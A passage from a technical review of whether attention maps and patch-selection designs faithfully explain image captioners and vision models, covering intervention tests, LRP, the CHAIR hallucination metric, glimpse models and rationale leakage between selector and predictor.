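| Film sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every dataset, so they contained information about which words matter. The adversary's weights did much worse on three of the four datasets. This is good evidence that attention is not arbitrary, but showing that the weights are useful for the task is weaker than showing that the original model relied on them for a given prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advised caution to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation of a decision.

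They also trained eight copies of the model from different random starts. On some data, the copies' weights varied so much that an adversary's unusual weights were less surprising. Later, in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) chose tasks where attention agrees well with feature importance and tested whether it increased people's trust and reliance. They concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation.

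### Which arguments carry over to captioning

The warning about encoders applies most directly to captioning. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, models with recurrent encoders often kept their decision until most of the items had been removed. The decision changed sooner when the encoder mixed only nearby words, and sooner still when it did no mixing. A captioner's convolutional encoder mixes information over a wide area, so its vectors are probably closer to those of a recurrent encoder than one would expect from the word "convolutional".

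These classifiers' output layer received only the attention average, whereas a captioner's also receives the hidden state and the previous word. Changing a captioner's attention weights may leave the word unchanged simply because the other two inputs are enough to predict it, as with "surfboard", so Jain and Wallace's concern applies more strongly to captions than to the texts they studied.

Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights is harder to transfer to captioning. A binary classifier outputs one number, which many different weighted averages can produce. A captioner assigns probabilities to thousands of words, so fewer changes to the weights should leave all of them intact. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that randomly shuffling the weights preserved the output much less well in question answering over news articles, the most open-ended of the original tasks. Jain and Wallace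 didn't test models that write sentences.

Whether the chosen word changes is also a poor measure, because the model has so many possible words to choose from. Serrano and Smith warned that in translation almost anything might flip the output. If "frisbee" has a probability of 0.31 and "ball" 0.30, a trivial change can reverse their order, so a captioning study should report the probabilities.

The first test should be to train a model with uniform weights because, as Wiegreffe and Pinter write, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On news topics, their model scored 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned weights, so they dropped that dataset. The captioner used in Prophet Attention kept about 94 percent of its CIDEr score without attention, which suggests that it could also produce many of its words without a map. But an average score doesn't show which words depended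 on attention, so the test has to be repeated word by word.

Jain and Wallace saw promise in hard, sparse attention because it makes the selected inputs responsible for the output by construction. In a captioner, this is true only of the context vector, because the rest of the picture can influence the word in other ways.

### Relevance maps for the image and the words

In *Explain and Improve*, Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) applied intervention tests to captioning. They trained two soft-attention captioners, one an LSTM with a sentinel like that of Lu and colleagues, the other with eight attention heads and a gate. In the ablation tests, both captioners had been trained on COCO and took a 14 by 14 grid of VGG features as input.

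They compared the attention maps with Grad-CAM and with layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP starts from the score of the chosen word and divides it among the inputs of each layer, working backwards to the pixels and the preceding words. In its basic form, the share that unit $j$ passes back to input $i$ is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\, \frac{y_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\, \text{sign}(z_j)}$$

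Here $y_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$, $z_j$ is the total of all contributions plus a constant, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a total of 2, and the unit has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive relevances of about 3 and −1. The second input counts as evidence against the word. Attention weights cannot represent such evidence because they are never negative.

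At the attention step, Sun and colleagues treated the weights as fixed and divided the relevance among the locations in the blend. LRP therefore accounts for what each location contributed, but not for how the picture determined the weights. Because LRP gives an estimate, they tested it by ablation.

For the image test, they divided the picture into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and covered the 20 that a method ranked highest with the average colour of the training data. They then generated a new caption with the LSTM captioner and counted how often the original object word was missing. As a control, they covered random patches. Across 9,645 object words, covering the patches chosen by LRP or by two other methods with pixel-level detail (Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation) removed the word more often than covering those chosen by attention.

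This is direct evidence that the attention maps missed pixels the model depended on. But the test favours detailed maps. The 20 patches cover only about 2.6 percent of a 224 by 224 picture, the same area as five squares of the attention grid, and a detailed map can spread them along the most informative edges of an object. The model also generated the whole caption again, so some words may have disappeared because of a change earlier in the sentence.

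In the word test, Sun and colleagues deleted the three most relevant preceding words from a fixed sentence, left the image unchanged, and measured the new probability of the target word. They tested only words after the sixth position, which have enough text before them. For the LSTM captioner, this gave 3,710 object words and 11,686 function words such as "in" and "the". Deleting words selected using LRP lowered the probability more often, and by more on average, than deleting words selected using gradients or at random. Random deletion also breaks the grammar, so the extra drop probably reflects the captioner's dependence on those words.

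An attention map has no counterpart to this second result because it doesn't include scores for words. For example, in "A red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in a field", the map for "field" can't show how much "grass" contributed to the prediction of that word. LRP scores both the picture and the text, but the two ablations don't show which mattered more. Measuring that would require changing the picture and the text separately and then together, with the same target word.

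Sun and colleagues also checked whether the maps could be used to tell correct object words from hallucinated ones. They used the 20 most frequent object words in the captions for Flickr30k, with 1,027 correct and 715 hallucinated cases. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct word scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Score for each word | AUC |
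|---|---|
| LRP map, fifth percentile of its values | 0.602 |
| One minus the sentinel's weight | 0.601 |
| Grad-CAM map, fifth percentile | 0.594 |
| Attention map, fifth percentile | 0.560 |
| Attention map, highest value | 0.517 |

None of these measures can reliably flag a single word. The height of the attention peak, which readers notice first, was hardly better than guessing. The sentinel's weight did about as well as LRP and takes no extra computation, so it is the more practical warning sign in captioners that have a sentinel.

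Sun and colleagues then used LRP in training. They strengthened the features that supported a predicted word, weakened those that opposed it, and trained the model on the resulting predictions. On Flickr30k, the average precision of frequent object words rose in all eight models, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. On COCO, it rose in five of eight. Scores for the whole caption changed little in most models, but one COCO model's CIDEr score fell from 107.4 to 103.0. The relevance scores thus contained useful information about errors, especially on the smaller dataset.

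### Words for objects that aren't there

Hallucinated objects are a useful test of what drives a caption, because no correct region exists for the word. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), by Rohrbach and colleagues, introduced the measure CHAIR, which compares the objects named in a caption with those in COCO's object outlines and human captions. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

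If two captions mention five objects between them and one of those objects is absent from its picture, the first score is 0.2 and the second is 0.5. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources of labels because either one alone misses some objects and inflates the hallucination rate.

CHAIR counts errors but doesn't identify their causes. A model may write "surfboard" because people who ride things at the beach usually ride surfboards, or because it mistook a kayak for one. Rohrbach and colleagues used two further measures, image consistency and language-model consistency, to reason about such causes. A simple version of the second measure gives the words before "surfboard" to a language model that has no access to the picture. If that model also gives "surfboard" a high probability, language habits are a plausible source of the error. A further test is to give the captioner a different photograph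 but the same preceding words. A word driven by habit should keep most of its probability.

Sun and colleagues found examples that point to both causes. In five hallucinated captions, the image received mostly negative relevance, which they interpreted as a sign that the words came mainly from the preceding text. In a sixth, the model wrote "A man holding a banana in his hand", and the yellow frisbee in the picture had positive relevance. The word "banana" did come from the image, but the model misidentified the frisbee. An attention map centered on the frisbee would be consistent with either cause, since attention can also fall there when the word comes from language habit.

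CHAIR is still used to evaluate vision-language models. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. A model has more chances to make an error in a longer description, so sentence-level scores for these descriptions aren't comparable with those for short captions. If each object had an independent 3 percent chance of being hallucinated, a caption with three objects would have about a 9 percent chance of containing an error, and a description with 20 objects about a 46 percent chance.

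### Deletion tests on vision-language models

The same kind of test works on recent vision-language models, even though they have many more layers and heads. In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) tested maps for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 32 billion parameters, as it answered questions about pictures. Shen's own method, also called GLIMPSE, weights attention by its gradients and combines it across layers and words.

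In the deletion test, Shen removed image patches in order of their score, starting with the highest, and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. The insertion test began with a blurred picture and restored patches in the same order. Confidence ran from 0 for the blurred picture to 1 for the intact one, and the table gives its average over the first 30 percent of patches. A faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

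| Source of the map | Rank correlation with people | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, averaged over layers | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| An earlier attention-gradient method, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| People's own maps | | 0.589 | 0.502 |

Raw attention and the earlier attention-gradient method had almost the same deletion score, although only the attention-gradient method agreed noticeably with people. So in a large model too, one map can be more plausible than another without being much more faithful. Raw attention was clearly less faithful than GLIMPSE on both tests, which is a good reason to do more than average the attention weights when mapping such a model.

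Maps made by people scored best, even though they contain no information about the model. This makes sense when the model answers correctly from the picture, because the evidence a person needs is often what any successful system needs. The explanation wouldn't apply to an answer the model produced without relying on the picture, since deleting the region a person would choose might not change that answer.

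The comparison lacks a control with randomly chosen patches, so the deletion scores don't show how much of the drop would have occurred whichever patches were deleted. The scores also average over whole answers. Once an answer has named a "clay tennis court", the later words about its surface are easier to predict and may stay likely even when patches are deleted. For a caption, the same test should give a separate result for each word.

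### A fair comparison of hard and soft captioners

None of these studies ran the same intervention tests on otherwise matched hard and soft captioners. Deng and colleagues trained matched models, but for translation and visual question answering, and compared their accuracy and the spread of their attention weights. They didn't measure how much a word changed when the model attended elsewhere.

A comparison of hard and soft attention in captioning would need the same encoder, decoder and training data for both, with the coverage penalty and the gate in both models or in neither. Each model would need several training runs, since maps can vary from one random start to another. Both models should receive the same human captions word by word, so that differences between the captions they would generate themselves don't affect the result.

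Forcing locations suits the hard decoder better, so it would not be a fair main test. Hiding pixels treats the two models more equally if they share an encoder. For each word, one would cover an area around the soft model's peak or the hard model's sampled location, then an equal area elsewhere, and compare $\Delta$. The hard model's posterior should be a separate condition because it uses the word itself. If the hard model's sampled locations gave larger values of $\Delta$ than the soft model's peaks on the same words, that would be the first direct sign that sampling makes the map a better account of the caption.

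## Limiting the model to what it selected

With hard attention, the decoder receives one annotation vector per word, but the encoder has already mixed information from much of the picture into that vector. In a stricter design, the model first picks a patch of pixels and then encodes only that patch, so the pixels outside it can affect the output only by influencing which patch the model picks.

### The glimpse loop

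Mnih and colleagues built their digit classifier of 2014 this way. It goes through four steps for each glimpse:

1. Cut a square patch out of the image around the current location. For centred digits, the patch is 8 by 8 pixels and the image 28 by 28.
2. Encode the patch and its coordinates separately, then combine them into one vector.
3. Update the hidden state from this vector and the previous state.
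4. Use the new state to compute the centre of a bell curve over the image, and draw the next location from that curve.

The first location is random. After the last glimpse, the network classifies the digit from its hidden state, and the reward for REINFORCE is 1 if the classification is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

With patches of a single size, unvisited pixels can't even influence where the model looks, because each new location depends only on the pixels it has already visited. To check this, one can fix the random draws, replace every unvisited pixel with noise and run the loop again. The locations and the final answer should be exactly the same. A hard-attention captioner would usually fail this check because all 196 annotation vectors help determine the sampled location.

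On centred digits, the model received at most 384 of the 784 pixels over six glimpses, yet it was about as accurate as an ordinary network that received the whole image and had an error of 1.35 percent.

### What still gets through

For larger images, Mnih and colleagues added wider patches around the same centre, each twice the width of the one before, and shrank them all to the same size. If the smallest of four patches is 12 pixels wide, the widest is 96 pixels wide and can cover 92 percent of a 100 by 100 image, at an eighth of the resolution.

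This version did best on cluttered images, where fragments of other digits surrounded the one it had to identify. With eight glimpses, its error was 10.83 percent, compared with 16.51 percent for a convolutional network that processed the whole image. Mnih and colleagues suggest that the model can ignore clutter by directing its glimpses elsewhere. But it still received much of the clutter in blurred form, so the result doesn't show how well a model confined to small patches would perform.

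Earlier glimpses can also affect the answer through the network's memory, as in a captioner, so explaining the answer requires the whole list of glimpses. The network also receives the coordinates of each glimpse, so it could base part of its answer on where it has looked. The coordinates add no information about unvisited pixels if each location depends only on earlier glimpses, but they can if the part that chooses the location has seen the whole picture.

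| Design | What determines the location | What else can affect the output |
|---|---|---|
| Glimpses of one size | Earlier glimpses | Earlier glimpses |
| Glimpses with a low-resolution view | Earlier glimpses and the low-resolution view | Both of these |
| Hard attention in a captioner | All annotation vectors and the hidden state | The average of the whole image, earlier samples and earlier words |

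### AdaptiveNN

*Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applied the glimpse idea to photographs and modern networks. Its system, AdaptiveNN, first processes a shrunken version of the entire image. One network then proposes a location for a full-resolution patch, and another estimates how much processing a further patch would help. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system stops and answers. Raising the threshold saves computation without retraining. At test time, the system uses the centre of the location distribution instead of sampling from it, so repeated runs give the same patches.

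Wang and colleagues compared it with networks of the same type that process the whole image. The table shows how many billions of arithmetic operations per image each needed for about the same accuracy.

| Task and network | Accuracy | Whole image | AdaptiveNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Transformer (DeiT-S) | 81.6% | 15.5 | 2.86 |
| ImageNet, convolutional (ResNet-50) | 79.1% | 12.1 | 3.37 |
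| Traffic signs, convolutional (ResNet-50) | 90.2% | about 76 | about 2.7 |

The saving is largest for traffic signs, which take up a tiny part of a large road scene.

AdaptiveNN is better at saving computation than at guaranteeing that the model used only the patches it selected. Its initial glance covers the whole scene, although Wang and colleagues write that it never senses the scene in its entirety. The system answers from a representation that starts with the glance and adds each patch. It also uses part of that representation to encode the next patch. For an easy photograph, the glance may supply most of the answer, and the patches would then be a poor explanation of it.

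The patches matter on average. ImageNet accuracy rose with each additional patch, though by less each time, and learned locations gave better results than random ones or ones picked with Grad-CAM. Neither comparison shows whether a particular answer depended on a particular patch.

### EVA and human-like glimpses

*EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) describes a testbed model that stays closer to the original loop. At each of 12 steps, the model takes an 8 by 8 pixel patch and a coarser view of the surrounding 16 by 16 pixels. A lower recurrent layer chooses the next location, and an upper one classifies the object. When the model's recent errors differ from their longer-term average, it samples the next location from a larger area. A gate controls how much each new glimpse changes the upper layer.

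Pan and colleagues asked whether more accurate models look at images less like people do. They trained EVA only on the category labels of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and compared its glimpse sequences with recorded human gaze. Their combined gaze score subtracts what a model would get by always looking at the centre, so a model that does no better scores around zero.

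| Model | Accuracy | Gaze score |
|---|---|---|
| Design of Mnih and colleagues, one patch size | 62.27% | −0.041 |
| EVA without its convolutional network | 62.41% | 0.057 |
| EVA with only the convolutional network | 69.99% | −0.023 |
| EVA-Mobile, with a pretrained network | 76.14% | 0.080 |
| EVA | 79.77% | 0.064 |

Pan and colleagues call the trade-off an "alignment tax". If a strong network can recognise an object from almost any patch, training puts less pressure on the model to look where a person would. This is consistent with EVA-Mobile being 3.6 points less accurate than EVA but having a higher gaze score.

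The rest of the table is less clear. Adding the convolutional network to a version that already had the gate and the variable sampling raised accuracy by 17 points. All four separate gaze measures got slightly worse, yet the combined score rose from 0.057 to 0.064. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so small differences in gaze score could be due to chance. The trade-off seems real for some designs, but greater accuracy does not require a fixed loss in gaze score.

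The limit is also loose on images this small. Twelve patches of 64 pixels can cover up to 768 of the 1,024 pixels, and each coarse view covers another quarter of the picture. To test how much the choice of location mattered, Pan and colleagues replaced it after training.

| Locations used | EVA | Design of Mnih and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| The model's own, in shuffled order | 71.3% | 61.3% |
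| Random | 70.5% | 43.5% |
| Always the centre | 57.6% | 45.1% |
| Always one corner | 19.6% | 12.8% |

EVA lost only 9.3 points with random locations, probably because 12 random glimpses still show much of the object. It lost almost as much when it visited its own locations in a different order. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that the order of the glimpses matters, but part of the drop may have occurred because the network had not trained on shuffled sequences.

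A single sequence of glimpses can also decide the answer. In one example, two runs on the same picture took different glimpses, and one ended with "airplane" and the other with "dog".

On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, the limit reduced accuracy more. EVA-Mobile reached 71.92 percent, while an ordinary pretrained MobileNet that received the whole image reached 80.36 percent with a quarter of the computation. So a model that uses glimpses doesn't automatically need less computation.

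These systems were all tested on tasks other than captioning. Mnih and colleagues used digits and a simple game of catching a ball, and Pan and colleagues used image classification, including on COCO photographs. AdaptiveNN's 17 benchmarks cover recognition, searching for digits, detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays and controlling a robot. The accuracy figures are only a rough guide to how much a captioner would lose by being limited to glimpses, because a caption has to name several things and how they relate, while a classifier can often answer from one detail.

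### Vision-language models that crop

Wang and colleagues also built their method into a vision-language model that controls a robot arm. The model receives the instruction, the low-resolution glance and the selected patches, and outputs movements instead of sentences. It matched the version without selected patches at about a fifth of the computation, and it completed more tasks when allowed more patches. But the model always receives the glance too, so a list of the selected patches does not include everything that could have influenced a movement.

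General-purpose vision-language models that crop or zoom before answering usually have the same weakness. The model writes the coordinates of a region, and a program cuts out the region, enlarges it, and adds it to the model's input, which still includes the original picture and the text so far. A log of crops therefore shows which regions the model received at higher resolution, but the model may have based its answer on the original picture or the question.

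To find out, one can replace the requested crop with another of the same size and keep everything else fixed. In an invented example, someone asks about a photograph of a bus:

| Question | Requested crop | Crop of the road | No crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What number is on the bus?" | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| "What colour is the bus?" | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The figures are the probabilities of the original answer. Only the answer about the number depended on the crop, although the model zoomed in on the bus both times. The test has to start before the model writes anything that reveals the answer, because if its reasoning already contains "the number is 42", changing the crop will have little effect.

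### When the choice of patch carries the answer

A model could discard the original picture and answer only from the crop. The selection would then be binding, but a difficulty remains, which researchers have studied mostly in text models. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) set out a design with two parts, trained together. A selector marks a few words of a text, and a predictor gives the answer from those words alone. If $m_s$ is the selector, $m_p$ the predictor and $x$ the text, the output is

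$$m(x) = m_p\big(m_s(x) \odot x\big)$$

The selector returns 1 for each word it keeps and 0 for each word it drops. Training rewards extracts that are short but contain enough to get the right answer, so nobody has to label the important words.

The predictor sees only the extract, but the selector reads the whole text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, pointed out that the selector can work out the answer and pass it on through the words it selects. They call the result a Trojan explanation, because the extract carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect.

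The same thing could happen with image patches. In a hypothetical example, a selector sees the whole photograph and passes one patch, with its coordinates, to a predictor that must choose between "frisbee" and "ball".

| Object in the photograph | Patch passed on | What the patch shows | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisbee | Lower left | Grass | "frisbee" |
| Ball | Lower right | Grass | "ball" |

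The predictor is always right even though it receives only grass, because the position of the patch encodes the word. Removing the coordinates wouldn't be enough to prevent this, since the selector could still send grass for "frisbee" and sky for "ball". On a 14 by 14 grid, the choice of one location can distinguish up to 196 words, which is enough when the preceding words have already narrowed the options.

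A reader would at least notice that grass is an odd explanation for "frisbee". Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more deceptive case, the dominant selector, which decides from one part of the input and then shows another part that looks reasonable. Suppose a selector tends to choose "woman" when a photograph shows a kitchen, and then passes the predictor a patch of long hair. Of 100 photographs of people with long hair, 60 show women and 40 show men. The selector passes on the hair in 57 of the photographs of women and 3 of the photographs of men, and passes on the shoes in the rest. Among the photographs where the predictor receives hair, 95 percent show women, so it learns to treat hair as almost conclusive evidence of a woman. The hair looks like the reason for the word, but much of its value as evidence comes from the selector's use of the kitchen.

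An intervention test therefore has to rerun the selector after changing the image. If someone replaces the kitchen with a garage but keeps the selected patch fixed, the word can't change, so the kitchen will seem not to matter even if it influenced the selection. If the selector is rerun and now selects the shoes, and the word becomes "man", the kitchen did matter.

Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for signs of this in trained text models. They trained a separate classifier to predict the model's decision from only the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without any words. On IMDB film reviews, it was right 69.1 percent of the time for the jointly trained design of 2016, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They note that this doesn't prove the predictor used the pattern. Some of the signal could come from the reviews themselves, for example if negative reviews tend to put their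 verdict in a different place. But nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using the pattern.

A glimpse model with patches of one size avoids the problem because its selector receives information only from patches the model has already processed. If the selector also receives a low-resolution view, it can pass on information from that view. A captioner that used features of the whole image to choose a crop would have the problem in full, because its selector could pass on information from anywhere in the image.

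### Remedies

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Pinter and colleagues trained the word selector and the predictor separately. Their method, FRESH, first trains an ordinary model on full texts and uses its attention weights or gradients to score each word. It keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, and trains a new predictor on these extracts alone. The scores don't have to reflect how the first model made its predictions, because the new predictor sees only the extract. Separate training is much easier, and Jain and colleagues report that it gives better predictions than joint training.

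Separate training also removes the training pressure on the selector to develop a code with the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg's results suggest that this helps but doesn't solve the problem. The table shows the percentage of cases in which their classifier predicted the decision from the pattern alone.

| Dataset | Guessing | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (SST-2) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
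| News topics (AGNews) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |
| Product reviews (Elec) | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |

FRESH leaks less on four of the five datasets but stays above chance on all five. It chooses extracts using scores from a model trained on the task with the full text, so its choices can still reflect a hidden decision.

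Jacovi and Goldberg proposed a different order, predict-select-verify. The predictor first decides from the full input. A selector then looks for a part of the input that leads the same predictor to the same decision, and the system checks that it does. A captioner would write "frisbee" from the whole photograph and then find a patch from which it would also write "frisbee". The selection can't cause the decision or make it less accurate, because the decision comes first.

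This method loses the guarantee this section began with, because the predictor sees the full picture again and the patch shows only what would have been enough for the prediction. Many patches may pass the check, including the woman's arm or even a piece of sky that happens to favour the word. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore select evidence for one answer over a particular alternative, such as "frisbee" rather than "ball". Their examples show that this can be done, but not how often the chosen evidence is good. The predictor also has to train on partial inputs, or the check will measure how it reacts to unfamiliar inputs.

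A selector with no information about the task would remove the conflict, since it could only summarise the input. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this hard to achieve and write that no current model achieves it. Rewarding extracts that people find convincing is no substitute because, they argue, it gives the system an incentive to persuade, which is most harmful when its answer is wrong.

### When to accept the limit

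Limiting a model to what it selected usually makes it less accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg collected 25 comparisons between text models that predict from an extract and similar models that read the full text. The median increase in errors was 20 percent, so a model that was wrong 10 percent of the time would be wrong 12 percent of the time. The increases ranged from zero to 199 percent, and the architectures varied too much to rank the methods by these figures.

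For captions, the loss of context is probably the larger problem. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers 8 percent of a 224 by 224 crop. It might show a hand or a frisbee, but the word "throwing" may depend on both and on the woman's posture. The captioner could take several glimpses before each word and rely on its memory for the rest, but then every word depends on a growing list of patches. It also couldn't start from the average of the whole image.

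Limiting the model to what it selected also makes training harder. Mnih and colleagues found it difficult to learn a choice among more than 25 fixed locations, far fewer than the 196 on a captioner's grid, so they used continuous coordinates instead. The early designs also scale poorly. In a comparison by Pan and colleagues, the 2014 design reached only 11.26 percent on ImageNet-100. Wang and colleagues got their best results with reinforcement learning, while Gumbel-Softmax hardly beat random locations. Gumbel-Softmax is the easier method and helped Deng and colleagues in translation, but it may not help here.

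Limiting the model to the patches it selected is most attractive for large pictures with small targets, such as road scenes, where it saves computation and may not reduce accuracy. It also makes sense when someone may dispute a result and the operator has to show which pixels the system received. In that case, the operator has to either remove the low-resolution view or store it with the patches as part of the evidence.

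If the aim is only to keep a known region, such as a face or a number plate, out of a caption, blanking that region before the encoder runs gives a firmer guarantee than learned selection and works with any captioner. For most other captions, it is more practical to let the model use the whole picture and run intervention tests on the words that matter.
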